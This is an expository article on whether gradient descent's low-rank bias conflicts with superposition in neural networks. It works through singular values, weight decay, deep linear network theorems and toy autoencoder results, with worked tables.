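# Low-rank bias and superposition: can trained networks use few directions and still hold many features?

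## Rank, features and superposition: what the two claims say

Low-rank bias and superposition are two claims about how a trained neural network uses the space inside its layers. Low-rank bias is the claim that gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly making small changes to its weights to lower its error, favours weights that concentrate on a few independent directions and leave the others weak or empty. Superposition is the claim that a network represents more properties of its input than its layers have dimensions, which is possible because the directions for those properties can overlap. The first claim comes from the mathematics of optimization, and the second comes from interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a network represent. The claims seem to conflict because we would expect a network that is short of dimensions to use all the ones it has.

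The answer matters to anyone who inspects a network for unwanted knowledge or behaviour. If features overlap, an auditor who examines neurons one at a time will see mixtures of features, and a simple linear test can miss a feature that the network carries. If the weak directions of the weights hold nothing, the auditor can discard them and study the smaller set that remains. But if they hold rare features, discarding them may remove the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

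### Layers, singular values and rank

A layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, usually adds a constant vector (the bias), and passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function. Theorists most often use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer's width, m, is its number of outputs. Each output is a neuron, and the outputs for one input together form the activation vector.

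The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the input (1, 1) to (3, 3), three times as long in the same direction, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that either stay perpendicular after the multiplication or are sent to zero. The factors by which the matrix stretches them, here 3 and 1, are its singular values. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero, here 2. If all four entries are 1.5 instead, the matrix still stretches (1, 1) by 3 but sends (1, −1) to zero. Its rank is then 1, and a layer with this matrix passes on only the sum of its two inputs.

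A tiny change to a matrix can change its rank in this strict sense. The matrix with rows (1.51, 1.49) and (1.49, 1.51) has singular values 3 and 0.02, so its rank is 2 again, although the entries have barely changed. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, describe two ways around this. One is to treat singular values below some cutoff as zero, which makes the answer depend on the cutoff. The other is the stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared entries, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. The stable rank is (9 + 1)/9, about 1.11, for the first matrix above, whose singular values are 3 and 1, and about 1.00004 for the nearly constant one.

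The stable rank lies between 1 and the rank, and equals the rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal. If each singular value is half the one before, the stable rank stays below 4/3 however large the matrix is. It can also be misleading. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has rank 101 and stable rank 2, but deleting the column that carries the large value raises the stable rank to 100, as an example of Ipsen and Saibaba's implies. A low stable rank shows that one or a few directions dominate, but not whether the network uses the others.

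### Implicit bias and weight decay

A large network has far more weights than its training data can determine, so many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some of these solutions rather than others. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats this selection as a separate problem from fitting the data.

When many solutions fit equally well, the training procedure and its starting point determine which one is reached. Suppose a model has two weights and one requirement, w₁ + w₂ = 2. The pairs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all satisfy it. Since the error depends only on the sum, gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount at every step. From (0, 0) it ends at (1, 1), which has the smallest sum of squares of all the solutions. From (1, −1) it ends at (2, 0), which fits equally well. *A Unified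 Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025) recounts earlier proofs that identify the selected solution by its norm or by its margin (the distance it keeps from the boundary between classes). These proofs cover linear models and networks whose output scales in a regular way with their weights.

Weight decay is a more explicit preference. At each step, training shrinks every weight by a small fraction. In plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding a penalty λ‖W‖² to the error, where ‖W‖² is the squared Frobenius norm and λ sets the strength; in other optimizers the match is only approximate. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, translates this penalty on weights into a penalty on functions. Let R(f), the representation cost of a function f, be the smallest squared weight norm with which a network of given depth can compute f. Minimizing error plus λ‖W‖² over weights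 is then the same as minimizing error plus λR(f) over functions. Weight decay therefore favours functions with low representation cost. For linear networks, which lack the nonlinear step, the representation cost divided by the number of layers approaches the rank of the whole map as depth grows.

Low-rank bias is the claim that something similar holds for the networks people actually train. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracked the singular values of weight matrices during the training of image classifiers, image generators, speech recognizers and language models. The large values grew disproportionately, and weight decay strengthened the effect. The matrices' effective rank fell. This is a graded count similar to the stable rank, so "low rank" here means that a few singular values dominate, not that the others vanish.

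### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions but does not commit to any of them. Its examples range from curves in an image to the difference between singular and plural words. In the simplest account, each feature i has a direction wᵢ in the space of activation vectors, and the activation vector h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's current value fᵢ. If the d directions are the columns of a matrix W and f is the vector of feature values, then h = Wf. The conjecture that real networks work at least roughly this way is called the linear representation hypothesis.

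One can read feature i back by taking the inner product of h with wᵢ, which means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. This gives ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ plus a contribution ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩fⱼ from every other feature j, called interference. Interference vanishes when the directions are perpendicular, but m dimensions hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so some interference is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions. It is usually an error, but when two features tend to occur together, each can help to reconstruct the other.

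Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition by two conditions:

1. Every feature in the set has a direction that overlaps the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
2. Some decoder, meaning a function from h back to estimates of the features, recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

They measure recovery by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average.

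The first condition distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, with which it is often confused. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of two features that lie along two neurons. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, so interpretability researchers would call the neurons polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the directions are still perpendicular and rotating them back restores the original code.

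The second condition excludes codes that pack features into shared dimensions without making them recoverable. Suppose two features share one dimension with W = [1, 1], so that h = f₁ + f₂. When h equals 1, one of the features is present, but no decoder can determine which. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) applies a looser test to its toy model, which this code would pass because the test requires only that more than m feature vectors have length near 1. That test is convenient for counting features, but it doesn't establish that they can be recovered.

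Neither condition requires more features than dimensions, since two directions can overlap even in a very wide layer. The superposition hypothesis adds the requirement that d is larger than m.

### Two features in one dimension

Changing one sign makes the crowded code work. Suppose two independent features each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Storing them with W = [1, −1] gives h = f₁ − f₂. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement antipodal because the two directions are opposite. The decoder is ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

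| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | Decoded values | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The decoder fails only when both features fire at once, because they cancel and the input looks empty. The expected total error is 2p². Giving the single dimension to one feature and decoding the other as 0 gives an error of p. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and its error is much lower for rare features. At p = 0.05, sharing gives 0.005 and dropping a feature gives 0.05. This comparison slightly favors sharing, because the decoder could guess the dropped feature's average instead of 0. That would lower the error from dropping a feature to p(1 − p) and move the break-even point to one third.

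Without the ReLU, a linear decoder explains at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. It can only multiply h by a fixed number and add a constant, so any estimate of f₁ that rises when the first feature fires must fall by as much when the second one does. The covariance of f₁ with h is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation is 1/2. With the ReLU, the decoder's R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which approaches 1 as p falls.

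Prieto and colleagues therefore call superposition non-linear when only a nonlinear decoder meets the tolerance, and linear when a linear decoder suffices, as it can when features are strongly correlated. Researchers often test for a named property with a linear probe, which is a linear readout fitted to activations. In this example, a probe would get mediocre scores on two features that the layer carries almost perfectly, so a low probe score does not show that a feature is absent. Shi and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

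### Features, width and rank

The matrix W, which holds the feature directions, has m rows and d columns, where m is the width and d is the number of features. Its rank r therefore cannot exceed m. Rank limits how many directions can be mutually perpendicular, but not how many different directions there can be. For example, if r is 2, the directions all lie in a plane, which contains infinitely many different directions.

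Part of the confusion is over what "low" is relative to. Elhage and colleagues point out that WᵀW, the d × d table of the feature directions' lengths and overlaps, is low-rank because its rank is at most the width m. Superposition is therefore low-rank by construction relative to the number of features. The stronger claim from optimization theory is that the rank is also below the width.

A layer can have low rank and still hold features in superposition. For example, a layer of width 3 can represent four features if the rows of W are (1, −1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, 0, 0). The first two rows each repeat the two-feature code, and the third neuron does nothing. The rank r is 2, the width m is 3 and the number of features d is 4, so r < m < d. A ReLU decoder recovers all four features with a total error of 4p².

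The two claims are in tension when we consider how much the network would gain by using the idle neuron. The calculation below uses the same four features and a decoder that reads each feature along its own direction and applies ReLU.

| Arrangement in three dimensions | Rank | Stable rank | Expected total error | At p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features alone, two dropped | 2 | 2 | 2p | 0.02 |
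| Two opposite pairs, one dimension empty | 2 | 2 | 4p² | 0.0004 |
| One opposite pair, two features alone | 3 | 2 | 2p² | 0.0002 |
| Four directions spread evenly, as a tetrahedron | 3 | 3 | about 1.3p² | 0.00014 |

Spreading the features out lowers the error, and the best code here uses all three dimensions equally. More generally, Shi and colleagues report that for directions of unit length, the total squared overlap is smallest only when all m singular values of W are equal. A network that minimized interference alone would therefore have the highest stable rank its width allows, whereas low-rank bias favors a low stable rank.

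How strongly the two conflict depends on the numbers. At p = 0.01, overlapping features instead of dropping two of them cuts the error fiftyfold, while going from rank 2 to the tetrahedron cuts it further by a factor of about three. A mild preference for low rank could outweigh the second gain without undoing the first. With thousands of features instead of four, a small number of directions would be more crowded, and leaving a dimension unused could increase the error much more.

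It is also not obvious that weight decay creates the preference. The three codes that keep all four features have the same squared Frobenius norm, 4, so a penalty on this matrix alone is equal for all three. A preference for rank 2 would have to come from something else, such as the effect of the penalty across several layers at once.

### The rank of weights, activations and functions

Low rank can describe a weight matrix, the activations a layer produces over a dataset, or the function the network computes, and these three ranks can differ. The rank of the activations is the rank of the matrix whose columns are the activation vectors for many inputs. Jacot gives two notions of rank for the function. The Jacobian of a function at a point is the matrix of slopes of its outputs with respect to its inputs, and the Jacobian rank is the largest rank this matrix has at any input. The bottleneck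 rank is the smallest k for which the function can be split into two steps with only k numbers passing between them. The Jacobian rank never exceeds the bottleneck rank, and for some functions it is smaller.

A layer's weight matrix, activations and Jacobian can have different ranks. For example, a layer with one input x and three neurons, ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), has a single column of ones as its weight matrix, which has rank 1. The inputs 1, 2 and 3 produce the activation vectors (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), which are independent, so the activations have rank 3. The Jacobian rank is still 1, because the activations trace a bent line through three-dimensional space and a line has only one direction at each point. The activations can also have lower rank than the weights. If every input to a ReLU layer without biases is a positive multiple of the same vector, the activations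 are all multiples of one vector too, so their rank is at most 1 even if the weight matrix has rank 3.

Published measurements divide along these lines. *Learning to Compress* (2024) defines a layer's local rank as the rank of the Jacobian from the input to that layer, averaged over inputs. In the three-neuron example, this measure would capture the bent line's single direction but not the three dimensions the line passes through. *Transforming Rank* (2026) cites a proof that, for layers that are smooth almost everywhere, the rank of the Jacobian from input to output cannot increase with depth. The same is not true of the rank of activations. The paper also warns of an ambiguity specific to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Some well-known results on rank collapse in transformers are about tokens, the pieces of text that the model processes together, becoming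 alike as depth grows. They are not about the directions in which features could lie.

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds that, in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, the effective rank of the activations drops sharply after a short initial phase. In the largest network, it reaches zero for most layers. This measure depends on a scale factor taken from the theory. It does not count directions in the sense used above, because a nonzero matrix cannot have an ordinary or stable rank of zero.

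Superposition is a claim about activations, specifically about directions in the space of h and what a decoder can recover from them. The theorems on low rank mostly concern weights or functions. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, a claim about the rank of the weight matrix W is also a claim about features, because the columns of W are the feature directions and its rank is the number of dimensions they span. In a deep network, the features of a layer depend on everything that feeds into it, and a bound on the rank of one weight matrix does not by itself bound the number of dimensions those features span.

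## The case that training keeps only a few directions

Most proofs of low-rank bias concern deep linear networks. L linear layers compute a single matrix, A = W_L ⋯ W₁, so depth adds nothing to what the network can compute, but it does change which A gradient descent reaches. Strong directions grow faster than weak ones, and weight decay penalizes many weak directions more than a few strong ones. Both effects get stronger with more layers.

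### Strong directions grow first

Take a single direction, and suppose that every layer multiplies it by the same number w. The whole network then multiplies it by σ = w^L, which is one of the singular values of A. Let g be the pull on this direction, meaning the rate at which the error falls as σ rises. A small change in one layer's w changes σ by w^(L−1) times as much. Gradient descent with very small steps therefore moves each layer at the rate g·w^(L−1), and each layer's movement reaches σ multiplied by w^(L−1) again. Adding up the L layers gives

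dσ/dt = L · w^(2L−2) · g = L · σ^(2−2/L) · g.

Arora, Hu and colleagues proved this growth law for whole matrices in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019). The proof covers gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) and a broad class of smooth error functions. It requires the weights to start balanced, meaning that W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for every pair of neighboring layers. Weights that start close to zero approximately satisfy this.

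With one layer, the exponent is 0, so a singular value's size doesn't affect how fast it grows. With two layers, the exponent is 1, and a value ten times as large grows ten times as fast under the same pull. With four layers, it grows about 32 times as fast, and the ratio approaches 100 as the number of layers increases.

Suppose the network has to learn a matrix with singular values 2 and 1. Its own two singular values start at 0.01, and their directions already match the target. Under squared error, the negative gradient with respect to each singular value σ is s − σ, where s is its target, so dσ/dt = L·σ^(2−2/L)·(s − σ). Solving this equation gives the following times.

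| Layers L | Larger value reaches 1.8 | Smaller value at that moment | Smaller value reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | time 2.3 | 0.90 | time 2.3 |
| 2 | time 1.9 | 0.30 | time 3.4 |
| 4 | time 2.6 | 0.04 | time 5.3 |

Stopping training of the four-layer network at time 2.6 would produce a matrix very close to rank one. With further training, the network would also learn the smaller value, because the data in this example determine the whole matrix. The larger value's head start affects the final matrix only if training stops early or the data leave some directions undetermined.

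Matrix completion is a problem of the second kind. The network is trained on some entries of a matrix and has to fill in the rest. Arora and colleagues used random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 or 10 and linear networks with two, three or four layers. Every layer was 100 wide, so the architecture did not limit the rank, and the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.001. Networks of every depth recovered the matrix when trained on many entries, but with few entries, the three- and four-layer networks made much smaller errors than the two-layer network and reached a lower effective rank.

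They also compared the networks with the matrix that has the smallest nuclear norm among all those that fit the visible entries. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and statisticians often minimize it as a substitute for rank. When few entries were visible, the trained networks had a higher nuclear norm than this matrix but a lower effective rank. Dividing the starting scale by two or four further lowered the effective rank of the two-layer networks, but a smaller starting scale made no visible difference to the deeper ones.

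### Rank rises one step at a time

*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) describes how a two-layer linear network trains from very small initial weights. It covers the symmetric case A = UUᵀ, where U is square, so the factorization doesn't limit the rank of A. While A is close to zero, the error is nearly a linear function of A, and each component of U grows exponentially at its own rate. The fastest-growing component soon outweighs all the others, so A is close to rank one well before it is large enough to change the error much.

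They show that training then resembles a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start from the zero matrix.
2. Add a tiny component in the direction that lowers the error fastest, which raises the allowed rank by one.
3. Train within that rank until the gradient vanishes.
4. Stop if no matrix of any rank would have a lower error. Otherwise return to step 2.

The two-value example above follows this pattern when L = 2. A singular value with starting size α and target s stays near zero until about time ln(1/α)/(2s), then rises quickly. With α = 0.01, the two values rise at about times 1.2 and 2.3. With α = 10⁻⁶, they rise at about times 3.5 and 6.9, so a smaller start keeps the network near rank one for longer.

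The proof is most complete for the first step. It requires that one direction have a positive initial pull larger than all the others, and that training start infinitely small with some component along that direction. If the error function is sufficiently regular and the resulting rank-one matrix fits the data as well as any matrix could, gradient flow ends there. For later steps, Li and colleagues prove that training leaves each stopping point in the direction the greedy procedure would choose, but they assume that it arrives there with some component along that direction. They expect this to hold except in special cases and leave the justification to future work. In a test on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with 30 percent of its entries visible, gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely as the starting scale fell.

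The same paper refutes an earlier conjecture that gradient flow from a tiny initialization always finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The counterexample is a 4 × 4 matrix completion problem. One completion has rank 2 and nuclear norm 400, and another has rank 1 and nuclear norm 20,002. Gradient flow reaches the rank-1 completion. Li and colleagues also cite a class of completion problems in which the rank falls during training while every norm grows without limit.

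Extra depth makes the effect less dependent on a tiny start. When a two-layer network has learned its first direction, the part of A outside that direction is of order α^(1−μ₂/μ₁), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the initial pulls on the two strongest directions. With three or more layers, that part is of order α, regardless of the exact depth. For example, if the second pull is half the first and α is 10⁻⁴, the part outside the first direction is of order 10⁻² with two layers and 10⁻⁴ with three or more. The proof for deeper networks assumes that training starts at a small multiple of the identity matrix and that a rank-one matrix can solve the problem.

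This mechanism delays rare features, but it never removes a direction that the data require, because the rank keeps rising until the error can't fall any further. In a linear network that learns to reproduce independent features under squared error, the pull on a feature is roughly proportional to how often it occurs. A feature present in one input in a thousand has a hundredth of the pull of one present in one input in ten, so with two layers it emerges about a hundred times later, which might be after a training run of ordinary length has ended.

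### What a direction costs

Weight decay can remove even directions that help fit the data. To see when this happens, we need the smallest possible total squared norm of L layers whose product is A.

For one direction and two layers, the weights must satisfy w₁w₂ = σ. The sum of their squares, w₁² + w₂² = (w₁ − w₂)² + 2σ, reaches its minimum of 2σ when the weights are equal. A whole matrix A can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values σᵢ on its diagonal and the columns of U and V are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The layers W₂ = UΣ^(1/2) and W₁ = Σ^(1/2)Vᵀ have the product W₂W₁ = A. Each layer's squared Frobenius norm equals the sum of the singular values, so the two squared norms add up to 2∑ᵢσᵢ.

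No other pair of layers costs less. The sum of the singular values is the trace of UᵀAV, meaning the sum of its diagonal entries, and if A = W₂W₁ this is also the inner product of W₂ᵀU and W₁V. An inner product is at most the product of the two norms, and multiplying by U or V cannot increase a norm. Therefore

Σσᵢ ≤ ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ ≤ ½(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²),

and the total cost is at least 2Σσᵢ, which is twice the nuclear norm.

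With L layers, the cheapest arrangement again divides each direction equally. Each layer multiplies the direction by σ^(1/L) and pays σ^(2/L) for it, so the minimum is

‖W₁‖² + ⋯ + ‖W_L‖² = L · Σσᵢ^(2/L).

For L above 2, the sum on the right is a power of a Schatten quasi-norm. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this formula for half the total norm, but its leading factor is printed as 2/L and should be L/2. The two agree only at L = 2. For example, if four layers each consist of a single weight of 1, half their total norm is 2, which is L/2.

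Dividing by L gives the penalty per layer. The table compares one singular value of 4 with two singular values of 2, which also sum to 4. It also lists the penalty for a very weak direction.

| Layers L | One value of 4 | Two values of 2 | One value of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.83 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 2.30 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 2.03 | 0.91 |

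As L grows, the exponent 2/L approaches zero. Any positive number raised to a power near zero is close to 1, while zero stays at zero, so the penalty per layer approaches a count of the directions in use. Jacot describes this limit for linear networks. Weight decay on a single layer instead favors spreading over more directions, since it penalizes two values of 2 less than one value of 4. The penalty favors few directions only when it acts on more than two layers in a row.

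Whether a direction survives depends on how much it reduces the error. The targets are again 2 and 1, with squared error and a penalty of (λ/2) times the total squared norm. For two layers, Balzano and colleagues give the known solution, which subtracts λ from every singular value and sets any negative result to zero. At λ = 0.5, the targets 2 and 1 become 1.5 and 0.5. For four layers, the best singular value σ for a target s minimizes ½(σ − s)² + 2λ√σ. With the same λ, this gives 1.61 for the larger target and 0 for the smaller. The deeper network shrinks the strong direction less and drops the weak one entirely.

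Weight decay eliminates more directions when the singular values start small. In the four-layer network, a singular value grows only while √σ·(s − σ) exceeds λ. Suppose λ = 0.15 and both singular values start at 0.01. This expression is 0.199 for the value with target 2, which grows, and 0.099 for the value with target 1, which shrinks to zero. Yet the best solution at this λ keeps the second direction at about 0.84. Keeping it adds 0.29 to the combined error and penalty, while dropping it adds 0.5. Slow early growth and weight decay can therefore eliminate a direction even when keeping it would lower the training objective.

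Depth strengthens this cost when there is weight decay, but the growth law alone does not minimize it, so we cannot assume that training without weight decay does. Arora and colleagues studied networks that learn a matrix from a set of linear measurements without weight decay. If the matrices that define the measurements commute (the order of multiplication does not matter) and training starts at a tiny multiple of the identity, any zero-error solution that training reaches has the smallest nuclear norm of all zero-error solutions, whatever the depth. In some of these problems, that solution is not a local minimum of any Schatten quasi-norm with a power below 1.

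A norm penalty can arise without explicit weight decay, both from dropout and in classification. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. Balzano and colleagues report that, for a two-layer linear network with enough hidden neurons and squared error, this is equivalent to penalizing the squared nuclear norm of the outputs on the training data. In classification, once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights can keep lowering the usual losses. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky show that the weights then converge in direction to a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the weight norm while classifying every example with a margin of at least 1. The theorems assume that multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the network's output by a fixed power of that factor. They do not guarantee that the stationary point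 is the true minimum.

### The rank-two theorem for leaky ReLU networks

In *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022) use these classification theorems to prove a low-rank result for a nonlinear network. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a fixed factor γ between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary ReLU replaces them with zero. The network has two layers and sorts inputs into two classes. Training changes only the first layer, and each neuron's output weight stays at +1/√m or −1/√m, where m is the width, so each neuron remains assigned to one class.

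The training inputs must be nearly perpendicular to one another. If all n inputs have the same length, their squared length must be at least 3n/γ³ times the largest inner product between any two of them. With γ = 0.5 and 100 examples, the cosine between any two inputs can be at most 1/2,400. For random Gaussian inputs, this takes on the order of a hundred million input dimensions, and the number required grows at least as fast as the square of the number of examples, apart from logarithmic factors.

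Under this condition, gradient flow from any start converges in direction to a weight matrix of rank at most two. The proof uses the fact that, at a stationary point, each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs. The weight on each input depends partly on whether the neuron responds to it positively or negatively. Because the inputs barely overlap, every neuron whose output favors the first class must respond positively to all examples of that class and negatively to all others. These neurons therefore share the same weight vector. The same holds for the second class, so the matrix has only two distinct rows.

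The resulting network separates the classes with a flat boundary, as a linear classifier would. Low rank can be harmful here because it can remove information that the task needs. Frei and colleagues describe data in four clusters, where opposite clusters share a label and every linear classifier is wrong half the time on new examples. If the data have enough dimensions to meet the condition, gradient flow still ends at a linear boundary. The trained network fits every training example but does no better than chance on new ones, although a wide enough network of this type could represent the correct rule.

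That result holds at any scale of the starting weights because it describes the limit of infinite training. A companion theorem covers ordinary gradient descent with a smoothed leaky ReLU. If the random starting weights and the step size are small enough, the stable rank of the first layer falls below a constant after one step and stays below it for the rest of training. The constant does not depend on the width, the input dimension or the number of examples.

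Frei and colleagues then tested the effect of starting scale on data that do not meet their condition. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the default starting scale of a common software library, the stable rank never fell below 74 in a million steps. With a scale 50 times smaller, it dropped to 3.25 and rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit. The two networks had nearly the same accuracy throughout. A network with a stable rank of 3.25 may still use other, much weaker directions.

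### Batch size, learning rate and decay

A different argument is based on the weight updates and needs no assumptions about the data. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one training example has rank at most one, because it is a column of error signals multiplied by the row of inputs to the layer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the gradients of a batch of B examples at each step, so each gradient update has rank at most B. Weight decay also multiplies the existing weights by 1 − 2ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay.

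After n more steps, the weight matrix is the sum of its old value, shrunk by (1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ, and n recent updates whose combined rank is at most nB. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, choose n large enough to make the old part negligible. They conclude that late in training the weight matrix, scaled to norm 1, lies within a distance ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

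B · ln(2/ε) / (2ηλ).

For a convolutional layer, which applies the same weights to many patches of an image, the bound is multiplied by the number of patches. The theorem holds for any starting scale, depth and training data, provided that ηλ is below one half and the ratio of the matrix's norms at successive steps approaches 1.

The bound is usually too large to restrict anything. With a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and ε = 0.01, it allows a rank of about 6.8 million. Galanti and colleagues concede that it is "not necessarily a small number" and stress that it does not grow with the size of the network. They compared it with the measured rank in a network 10,000 neurons wide, using a batch size of only 6 and a weight decay of 0.008. At ε = 0.01, the bound for that network is about 19,900, still more than the largest possible rank.

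Their experiments support the idea better than the bound does. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and measured each layer's rank by counting the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the average rank, as the formula suggests. They found that weight decay was necessary for the effect. Lower rank only slightly affected accuracy on new images.

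By the same argument, weight decay could also affect rare features. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, a direction that no update renews shrinks to 1 percent of its size in about 46,000 steps, or about six million examples with batches of 128. A feature that appears less than once in that many examples would nearly vanish between appearances unless updates caused by other features renewed its direction.

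Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, prove a much smaller rank for two-layer ReLU networks with a single output, trained with squared error and weight decay. The first layer ends training close to a matrix of rank two, or rank one if the decay is the same for all examples. The proof makes no assumption about the data or the scale of the initial weights, but it does assume that, at the end of training, the gradient is close to zero on every possible batch of a given size.

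The assumption that the gradient is exactly zero on every batch is much stronger than it looks. Swapping one example for another must leave the gradient at zero, so all the examples must contribute the same matrix, and the decay term must cancel it. The theorem gets its result because each contribution has rank one. But the rows of each contribution are also multiples of that example's input, so two inputs that point in different directions cannot contribute the same matrix unless it is zero. With constant decay, the first layer must therefore be zero unless all the training inputs lie on one line.

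Allowing small gradients does not solve the problem. If the data contain two perpendicular inputs, the distance in the theorem is at least 0.7 times the norm of the weight matrix. Even the zero matrix is only 1.0 times that norm away, so for most real data the theorem hardly constrains the weights. The link between weight decay and low rank in nonlinear networks rests more on experiments such as those of Galanti and colleagues than on this proof.

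### How far the theory has come

In their 2026 overview, Balzano and colleagues describe the mathematical theory as "almost entirely limited" to deep linear networks. One of the most detailed results they present covers every step of training. The network has square layers of width m, and its target is a matrix of rank r, far below m. Each layer starts as a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, so it stretches all directions equally. Gradient descent then learns within only 2r directions in each layer, while the other m − 2r singular values stay equal to one another and shrink together. For example, when the layers have width 30 and the target has rank 3, learning is confined to six directions in each layer.

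In that theorem, the low-rank part is the change in the weights. The final weights are also close to low rank only if the remaining directions start small or training shrinks them. The evidence from nonlinear networks is also about the change in the weights. Balzano and colleagues show how the next-to-last layer changes from its starting point in a small fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. In each network, a small share of the singular values of the change grows large, while the rest stay small. In the vision transformer, the deeper layers have a clear low-rank structure but the shallower ones do not.

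They also note that the best weights for nonlinear networks are often not low-rank. Part of their evidence is that low-rank adaptation, which retrains a finished model by adding a low-rank matrix to each chosen weight matrix, does not always match the performance of retraining all the weights. The proofs are difficult to extend to nonlinear networks because a nonlinear step destroys the exact low rank of the gradient and the alignment between neighboring layers, and because mathematicians do not yet understand well how singular values change through such a step.

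## The case that networks store more features than dimensions

Superposition never lowers the error of a linear network, but it can lower the error of a network with a single nonlinear step. Elhage and colleagues showed how this happens in a toy autoencoder small enough for them to read every feature's direction from the weights.

### The toy autoencoder

The model has to copy d feature values through a layer with m dimensions, where m is smaller than d. Each training step goes as follows:

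1. Draw a vector f of feature values. Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others.
2. Compress the vector to h = Wf, which has only m coordinates.
3. Reconstruct it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The matrix W that stores the features also reads them back, and b is a learned bias.
4. Multiply the squared error of each feature by that feature's importance, add up the results, and change W and b slightly to lower the total.

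After training, a column of W with length near 1 corresponds to a feature the model represents, and one with length near 0 corresponds to a feature it has dropped.

In one experiment, the model had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU represented only the five most important features, however rarely the features were active. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was active on every input, but it represented more than five as features became rarer. The less important features began to share dimensions first, in opposite pairs, and the sharing spread to the most important ones. When features became rarer still, more crowded arrangements replaced the pairs.

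A feature can therefore get its own dimension, share dimensions with others, or be dropped. The earlier example of two on/off features in one dimension shows when each outcome is best. Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I. The loss is Ip if the network drops the second feature, p if it drops the first, and (1 + I)p² if it stores both in opposite directions. At p = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the network drops the second feature if I is below 1/9, stores both if I is between 1/9 and 9, and drops the first if I is above 9. At p = 0.01, sharing is best for any I between 1/99 and 99. At p = 0.5, sharing never gives a lower loss than dropping a feature. Elhage and colleagues found the same three regions in trained models whose features vary in strength, and the best arrangement changes abruptly at the boundaries between regions.

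When features are rare, interference is easier to remove because most inputs that contain any feature contain only one. On such an input, the ReLU removes all negative interference, and a negative bias can cancel small positive interference.

Five equally important features in two dimensions show both effects. At p = 0.05, Elhage and colleagues found that the five directions form a regular pentagon. If the directions have length 1, each has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbors and −0.81 with the other two. If they instead have a squared length of 1.45 and every bias is −0.45, a feature with value 1 reads as 1 and the other four read as 0. But weaker values come out too low. For example, a value of 0.5 reads as 0.28.

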